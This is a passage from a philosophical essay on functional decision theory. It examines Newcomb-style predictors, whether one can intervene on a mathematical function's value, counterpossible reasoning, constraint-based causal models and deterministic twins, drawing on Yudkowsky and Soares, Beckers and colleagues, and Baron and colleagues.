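- A near match runs another function, g, which agrees with f on 99 of every 100 questions.
- A passport reader predicts one box for Scots and two for the English, in a world where 99 per cent of each group behave that way.

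If questions and agents are typical and nobody intervenes, H has an expected error of 10,000 for all three. To compare them for a decision, let r be the amount by which the probability of a full box would rise if f(x) were 1 instead of 0. Taking one box then gains an expected 1,000,000·r and loses a certain 1,000, so it is better whenever r is above 0.001.

If the noisy copy's output changes along with f(x), the box would be full with probability 0.99 instead of 0.01, so r is 0.98. Taking one box is then better by 979,000, which matches the difference between Yudkowsky and Soares's figures of 990,000 and 11,000. For the passport reader, r is 0 because a different decision wouldn't change the agent's nationality. The agent should therefore take both boxes, even though the predictor is just as accurate.

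The near match is the hardest case. An experimenter can distinguish it from the noisy copy by asking the same question 100 times. The noisy copy will make about one mistake, while the near match will make either none or 100. Under the earlier standard, computing f means giving f's output for every possible input, so the near match computes a different function. Relaxing this standard to count the near match as an approximate instance, because it agrees with f on most questions, would rely on another average. An agent facing a particular x needs to know whether the prediction would change on that question.

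The value of r seems to depend on where g came from. If the predictor built g by studying the agent, it would probably have built a different g for an agent with a different f, so r could be close to 1. The prediction then depends causally on the agent's earlier dispositions in the ordinary way. If programmers wrote g without ever examining the agent, there is no physical process by which a different f would have led to a different g. A functional decision theorist who still wants r to be high has to explain why supposing a different value of f(x) also changes g(x), even though g is a different function whose value at x could differ from f's.

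For the noisy copy, H's prediction also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation. Setting both printouts to 1 overrides any fault, so the box is certain to be filled and H predicts $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares get $990,000 because the predictor's device can still misfire when they intervene on F. Their F must therefore be something the two printouts depend on, not just a summary of them.

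Treating dependence as a matter of degree also weakens MacAskill's objection, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, about tiny physical changes. If r rises gradually as a process becomes more like a simulation of the agent, the recommendation switches from two boxes to one at r = 0.001, where both choices are equally good. An agent slightly on the wrong side of the threshold therefore loses almost nothing. This reply works only if r has a definite value that changes gradually. MacAskill's other objection, that there is no fact about which algorithm a process runs, also applies to r. The forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that functional decision theory may be underdefined and sketches a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid such difficulties. It also argues that decision theory shades into game theory whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions.

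## Setting a device's output and changing a mathematical function's value

Two devices that correctly compute the same function on the same input must print the same digit. Functional decision theorists need this logical connection because it distinguishes the predictor from the smoking lesion. But the interventions in causal abstraction act on devices, and it is not obvious that they can show what would follow if f(x) had a different value.

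Suppose f returns 1 for a prime number and 0 for any other number, and the question x is 17. Both devices print 1, so the agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. In another building, a third machine counts the primes below 20 and prints 8. If someone jams both devices so that they print 0, the agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and gets $1,000, but 17 is still prime and the third machine still prints 8. In a logical intervention, we would instead suppose that f(17) is 0 and change everything that depends on it to match, which might include the third machine's count.

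The difference can be put as an argument:

1. An intervention on a variable overrides the mechanism that normally determines its value.
2. A device whose output someone has overridden is not computing f.
3. What f returns for x does not depend on what any device prints.

So a joint intervention changes what the devices print but not what f returns. If this is right, the merged model, in which F summarises A and P, exactly describes what happens when both devices are jammed, but a functional decision theorist wants to know what happens when both are working.

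### Can the argument be resisted?

Asking the devices about 18 instead of 17 changes what they print without jamming them. Both devices then work normally and print 0, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000, just as under the joint intervention. The results match because the question affects the box and the payoff only through the printouts. The merged model's predictions therefore also hold for working devices that receive a different question, but they then describe f(18), while the agent faces the question about 17. The results no longer match if the question also affects the payoff in some other way. For example, if the transparent box held $100 for each unit of x, jamming the devices would pay $1,700 and asking about 18 would pay $1,800.

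Somebody could also rewrite the program on both devices so that it returns 0 for 17. Each device would then work as programmed but compute a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of their theory in which the agent similarly asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They find that this version doesn't remove the difficulty, because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change too, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function gets the other function's answer, which is the impossible supposition this version was meant to avoid.

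A jam could affect only the printer while the processor still arrives at 1, so the second premise might seem too strong. In that case the device does contain a run of f, but the printed 0 is not that run's output. Someone could also tamper with the device so that only its answer for the input 17 changes. This is the closest anyone can physically come to changing one value of f, but the device then computes a different function, because computing f means giving f's output for every input.

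The third premise is false if F is just the two printouts. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this reading, since they say they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition and remain agnostic about its nature. On this reading, a joint intervention on the printouts does change F, so there is no gap. But F is then like the shared reading of two clocks, and the logical tie plays no role. A defender who relies on that tie must therefore use F to mean f(x) itself.

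### A variable whose other values are impossible

An ordinary causal variable could have taken any of its values. A calculator that shows 6 could have shown 10 if someone had keyed in a different number. But 17 is prime in every possible circumstance, so f(17) could not have been 0. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause, such as "if f(17) were 0", a counterpossible. Some philosophers, called vacuists in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (Kasirzadeh, 2021), hold that all counterpossibles are true because no possible situation could make one false. On this view, an agent can't use counterpossibles to choose, because it would be true both that the agent would get $1,000 if f(17) were 0 and that it would get $6,000,000.

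Proofs also connect f(17) with other facts. If f(17) is 0, then either 17 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, or f is not a test for primes. If 17 has such a divisor, there are only seven primes below 20. The philosopher James Woodward requires the variables in a causal model to be independently settable, which means it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values, however the others are set. The value of f(17) and the number of primes below 20 do not meet this requirement.

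*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) develops Woodward's suggestions into a formal framework. In its first example, nobody can set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, but a standard causal model that contains all three variables allows it. An object's weight in pounds and its weight in kilograms raise the same problem, as do a gas's temperature and the speeds of its molecules. The framework therefore adds a set of permitted states to the model's equations. The result of an intervention is any permitted state that satisfies the remaining equations. If no such state exists, every statement about the result counts as true.

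In one example, an outside factor sets the temperature at 35°C. The model also contains the temperature in Fahrenheit, linked to Celsius by the usual conversion, and a patient who gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. Setting the Celsius variable to 40 makes the Fahrenheit variable 104, and the patient gets heatstroke. Setting the Fahrenheit variable alone to 104 leaves the model with no solution, because the equation for Celsius still gives 35, which is 95°F. The modeller also has to disconnect the Celsius variable by deleting its equation and letting the conversion constraint determine its value. The temperature is then 40°C, and the patient gets heatstroke.

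What one disconnects can make a difference. Suppose a point has the coordinates X = 3 and Y = 4, so that its distance from the origin is 5, and the model also contains that distance and the angle. There are at least three ways to set X to 4:

| What stays as it was | New position | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Y | (4, 4) | sideways |
| the angle | (4, 5.33) | outward along a ray |
| the distance | (4, 3) | around the origin |

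The instruction "set X to 4" is incomplete until someone adds which of the other quantities should keep their values.

### The two devices with constraints

The framework can express two different claims about F. Beckers and colleagues suggest combining a low-level and a high-level model into one, constrained by the map τ. With the partial map, which gives F no value when the devices disagree, the combined model rules out mismatched states. Suppose f(x) is 1 and someone sets A to 0. P remains at 1, so the model has no solution. If the modeller also disconnects P, the attempt to set one device becomes a joint intervention, because the constraint makes P equal 0 as well, and the payoff is $1,000.

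This is how a functional decision theorist wants the agent to reason, but the constraint doesn't hold for the devices. A technician can jam one device and leave the other running, whereas LDL and HDL always add up to their total. Beckers and colleagues treat disallowed interventions as having no solution, and say a more systematic understanding of which interventions are meaningful would be useful. Without one, the constraint only reflects the modeller's decision to ignore interventions on one device alone.

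The other claim is that F is the mathematical value itself. The constraint is then F = f(x), and A and P copy F. If x is 17, no permitted state has F equal to 0, so setting F to 0 has no solution. Disconnecting A and P doesn't change this, because disconnecting a variable removes its equation but leaves the constraints in place. Every statement about what the payoff would then be is vacuously true, as it is for a vacuist.

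Yudkowsky and Soares get a definite answer because their graph treats the function's value like any other variable on which one can intervene. In effect, an intervention may replace the equation F = f(x), and doing so makes both devices print 0. The mathematics of causal models allows this. But people can override a calculator's mechanism, whereas they cannot change whether 17 is prime, so drawing the graph this way requires assuming that one can intervene on a function's value, which is the claim that needs justification.

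A different extension of causal models, presented in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018), comes closer to what the theory needs. It represents systems at equilibrium and laws such as the ideal gas law. According to Beckers and colleagues, it allows constraints that are active only under certain interventions. A modeller could use it to make F = f(x) inactive whenever someone intervenes on F, but would still have to specify whether the fact that there are eight primes below 20 remains active as a constraint.

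### Doing without logical interventions

People who allow only physical interventions avoid these difficulties. They can change one device, both devices, or a common cause, such as the file from which both received their program. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Pearl's notion of causation is physical, although decision theorists have also used his graphs for logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues also require a model to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The value of f(17) meets only the first requirement, because we can measure it by running a working device but there is no procedure for making it 0.

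MacDermott and colleagues also mention that in the twins' prisoner's dilemma one could draw each twin's policy as a cause of the other's. They draw a single arrow from the agent to the twin because they describe the situation from one agent's point of view. The direction of a logical arrow thus depends on the point of view chosen, unlike the direction of an arrow from a switch to a lamp.

On the physical view, if two teams wrote f independently, there is no shared file to change, and a causal theorist who considers only the agent's own device will take both boxes. Many people find this hard to accept when the predictor's device is certain to print the same digit.

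A LessWrong post, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, rejects suppositions about impossible outputs but tries to serve some of the same purposes. It describes a robot that reads its own source code, turns left, and later simulates the code, which also turns left. At the time, the robot thought that it could have turned right. If that was true, it seems there must be a possible world in which the same code gives a different output, but no such world is consistent.

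One of the post's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before an agent decides, it doesn't know its output, and it can reason with plain "if" statements that hold in every case it can't rule out. It gets $1,000,000 if its device prints 1 and $1,000 if the device prints 0, so it prints 1. For anyone who knows that the output is 1, every statement that begins "if the device prints 0" is trivially true. An observer who knows the code therefore can't use these statements to judge whether the agent chose well. The post calls this relativism and considers it the view's main weakness. The view also fails to distinguish the predictor from a perfectly reliable smoking lesion, as does any appeal to what the agent knows.

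The post's author instead prefers policy-dependent source code. If the robot had turned right, its code would have been different, and it would have learned this by reading the code. This imagined world is consistent, but its past also differs from ours, because the programmers must have written something else. If two devices were loaded from one file, different code in the agent's device suggests a different file and hence a different prediction, but if independent teams programmed them, it's hard to see why a change in one team's work should change the other's. On that reading, the proposal gives the same advice as an intervention on a common cause.

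In the comments, a reader objects that a world in which the agent has different code may also differ from ours in other ways. Suppose an agent has learned that going left has always paid 10 and going right 5. A version of the agent that goes right anyway probably lives in an unusual world, where going right might well pay 100. An agent that compared its options this way could wrongly conclude that it should go right. The post's author replies that it is even stranger to imagine that a program that always picks the best option would pick the worse one, but accepts that nobody has yet worked out the proposal properly.

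### Reasoning from false mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the logical variable. They say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent doesn't need to handle every impossible supposition, only to know how a prediction of its action would change if its own algorithm had a different output, and that people already manage this fairly well. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) offers a philosophical foundation for such suppositions, but its scheme has not yet been formalized.

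The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who assumes that the conjecture is false wants to find everything that follows, and would welcome a contradiction because it would prove the conjecture. But a decision theorist who assumes that f(17) is 0 has to stop before reaching the contradiction, and needs a reason for stopping where they do.

Philosophers of explanation have tried to say how far to follow the consequences of changing a mathematical fact. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) discusses two kinds of North American cicada, one that emerges every 13 years and one that emerges every 17. Ecological conditions limit the life cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas' predators also appear at regular intervals. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators on cycles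 of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while one with a 13-year cycle coincides only with predators on cycles of 1 or 13. The fact that 13 is prime therefore helps explain the 13-year life cycle, and it seems right to say that if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

Baron and colleagues evaluate this statement like any other about what would have happened: they hold some facts fixed, change the one in question, and trace the effects on everything else. They consider the objection that supposing false mathematics leads to absurdity. If 5 + 7 were 13, then, since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would equal 13. Subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and further steps make all numbers equal. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much fixed, including the fact that 5 + 7 is 12. Similarly, someone who wonders what would have happened if John had worn his blue jacket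 does not also hold fixed that he wore the green one and conclude that blue is green.

They hold fixed as much mathematics as they can without contradiction. To make 13 composite, they replace multiplication with a variant in which 2 times 6 is 13 and all other products are unchanged. Cycles of 2 and 6 years then count as dividing 13, so a 13-year cycle is no longer the best way to avoid predators.

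They also argue that such a supposition does not just change the meaning of the word "13". The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet we can sensibly ask what would follow in either case. Even in the impossible case, we are asking about the hypothesis and not about the words. This argument seems good, and it applies equally to f(17).

Kasirzadeh objects that there is no clear way to avoid absurd contradictions, that there is sometimes no robust way to trace what follows from the change, and that the supposition adds nothing to the explanation. Arithmetic supports the first two objections. With the new multiplication, 2 × (2 × 3) = 2 × 6 = 13, but (2 × 2) × 3 = 4 × 3 = 12. So either the grouping of factors now matters, or other products have to change too. Addition has not changed, so six two-year cycles still last 12 years. A predator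 that appears every two years would still be absent in year 13, unless we also change how multiplication applies to insects.

Other philosophers are more optimistic. *Against Vacuism* argues that some counterpossibles in science are true and others false, once we seriously consider impossible worlds. *Mathematical Causation* goes further and holds that mathematical constraint is a kind of causation, because it behaves the same way under interventionist treatment as a plainly causal constraint. If so, f(x) might be a cause of the printouts, but we would still need to know which other facts an intervention on it would leave unchanged.

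There is also an important difference between explaining cicadas and choosing boxes. Baron and colleagues assume from the start that the statements about cicadas are true, and look for a procedure that gives this verdict. Decision theorists disagree about the verdict itself. To see how much this matters, suppose the agent's device looks numbers up in a stored table of f's values, while the predictor's device tries to divide 17 by each smaller number. Two sets of assumptions fit the supposition that f(17) is 0:

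| What we hold fixed | What we give up | A | P | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both devices print what f returns | 17 has no divisors except 1 and itself | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 17 has no such divisors, and the predictor's device divides correctly | the predictor's device prints what f returns | 0 | 1 | 1,001,000 |

The actual payoff, with f(17) equal to 1, is $1,000,000. The first set of assumptions therefore favors taking one box and the second favors taking both. We can't choose between them by holding as much fixed as possible without a way to compare a fact about division with a fact about what a device computes. Yudkowsky and Soares want the first set because they expect two well-functioning calculators to agree even if their designs differ. This preference may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the procedure.

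### Deterministic twins

Exact copies may seem to make this unnecessary. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program are far apart and receive identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Even if they were offered $10 million to make the boards differ, they would fail, because both would try the same thing.

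Supporters of a joint choice conclude that the mismatched outcomes are not available, and that the causal theorist calculates with payoffs nobody should expect. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its copy will send the money. The causal calculation gives an expected payoff of $10,000 for sending the money and $11,000 for taking it. But an agent that sends the money should expect to receive $1,000,000, because its copy will send the money too.

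The example is very persuasive about what to expect. But evidential decision theorists already choose by what they should expect, so the example doesn't show that anything like an intervention connects the copies. And, as with the two devices, if we count only the outcomes that are strictly possible, we must also exclude one of the two matching outcomes.

Defenders can reply that every choice in a deterministic world has only one possible outcome, settled by the past and the laws of nature, and we deliberate anyway. The causal theorist has no easy answer to this. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses two natural beliefs about a deterministic world: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Giving up either is widely thought to cause trouble for causal decision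 theory. In 2023, the philosopher Gallow proposed a way to keep both, but the post expresses doubt about it.

For the twins, the result depends on which of the two beliefs we give up. A small breach of the laws in one room just before the choice changes only that copy's action, while a different state of the program before the copying changes both. Both changes are logically possible, so the twins do not require false mathematics. But we still have to choose between intervening on an instance and intervening on a common cause, and neither change helps with two calculators that were never copied from anything.

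The earlier distinction between a person and the decision procedure inside them suggests another reply. The whiteboards match because somebody copied an entire mind. A predictor that ran only the agent's decision procedure could predict which button the agent presses but not what the agent draws. On this view, the person is a longer calculation that contains the procedure, and only the procedure controls the prediction.

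Suppose one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, another person uses a different calculator to test whether 1331 is prime, and one step is to check whether 7 divides it. It is more natural to say that the bet and the longer calculation both depend on the same fact than that the longer calculation caused the bet. This makes the twins less mysterious and correctly identifies what the two runs share. But 7 does not divide 1331, so to say what this fact controls, we have to consider what would have happened if it did. The reply replaces control by a person with control by a mathematical value, and it still needs a theory of how a mathematical value controls anything.

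### What abstraction theory would need as input

Every definition of abstraction compares two ways of reaching a high-level result. One is to intervene in the detailed model and summarise the outcome. This can't be done for a logical intervention that sets f(17) to 0, because no detailed model describes a world in which f(17) is 0. Causal abstraction can check whether a simple account of a dependence agrees with a detailed one, but only once there is a detailed account.

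Experiments can show how a physical system responds to a change. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives the example of a 1,000-ohm resistor with a voltage of 1 volt and a current of 1 milliamp. These values are the same whether the power supply fixes the voltage or the current. Swapping in a 2,000-ohm resistor lowers the current to half a milliamp if the supply fixes the voltage, but raises the voltage to 2 volts if the supply fixes the current. We can't predict which will happen from the resistor alone, so a causal model has to include the supply.

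According to the post, which "what if" questions to support is mainly the modeller's choice. But some sets of questions take much less information to support than others, which makes certain models natural for a given system. A defender of functional decision theory could similarly argue that "what if f(x) were different?" belongs to a natural set of questions about predictors and copies. However, anyone who doubts an answer about the resistor can test it by swapping the resistor, while there is no corresponding experiment for the primality of 17.

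Before the definitions could be applied to a logical intervention, somebody would have to specify:

- which mathematical facts are variables in the detailed model, and which of them keep their values when f(x) changes;
- which physical processes follow f(x), including those that compute it by another method or compute something closely related;
- what would count as evidence that these specifications are correct.

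With the first two items, a modeller could test the merged variable F in the usual way. Suppose the third machine pays the agent $500 if it ever counts seven primes below 20. The agent gets $1,000 under the joint intervention that makes both devices print 0. If supposing that f(17) is 0 also lowers the count to seven, the agent gets $1,500, and a model in which F summarises only the two printouts is wrong by $500. If the count stays at eight, that model is right. The modeller can use the definitions to detect the error or confirm the model, but only after someone has specified how many primes below 20 there would be if f(17) were 0.
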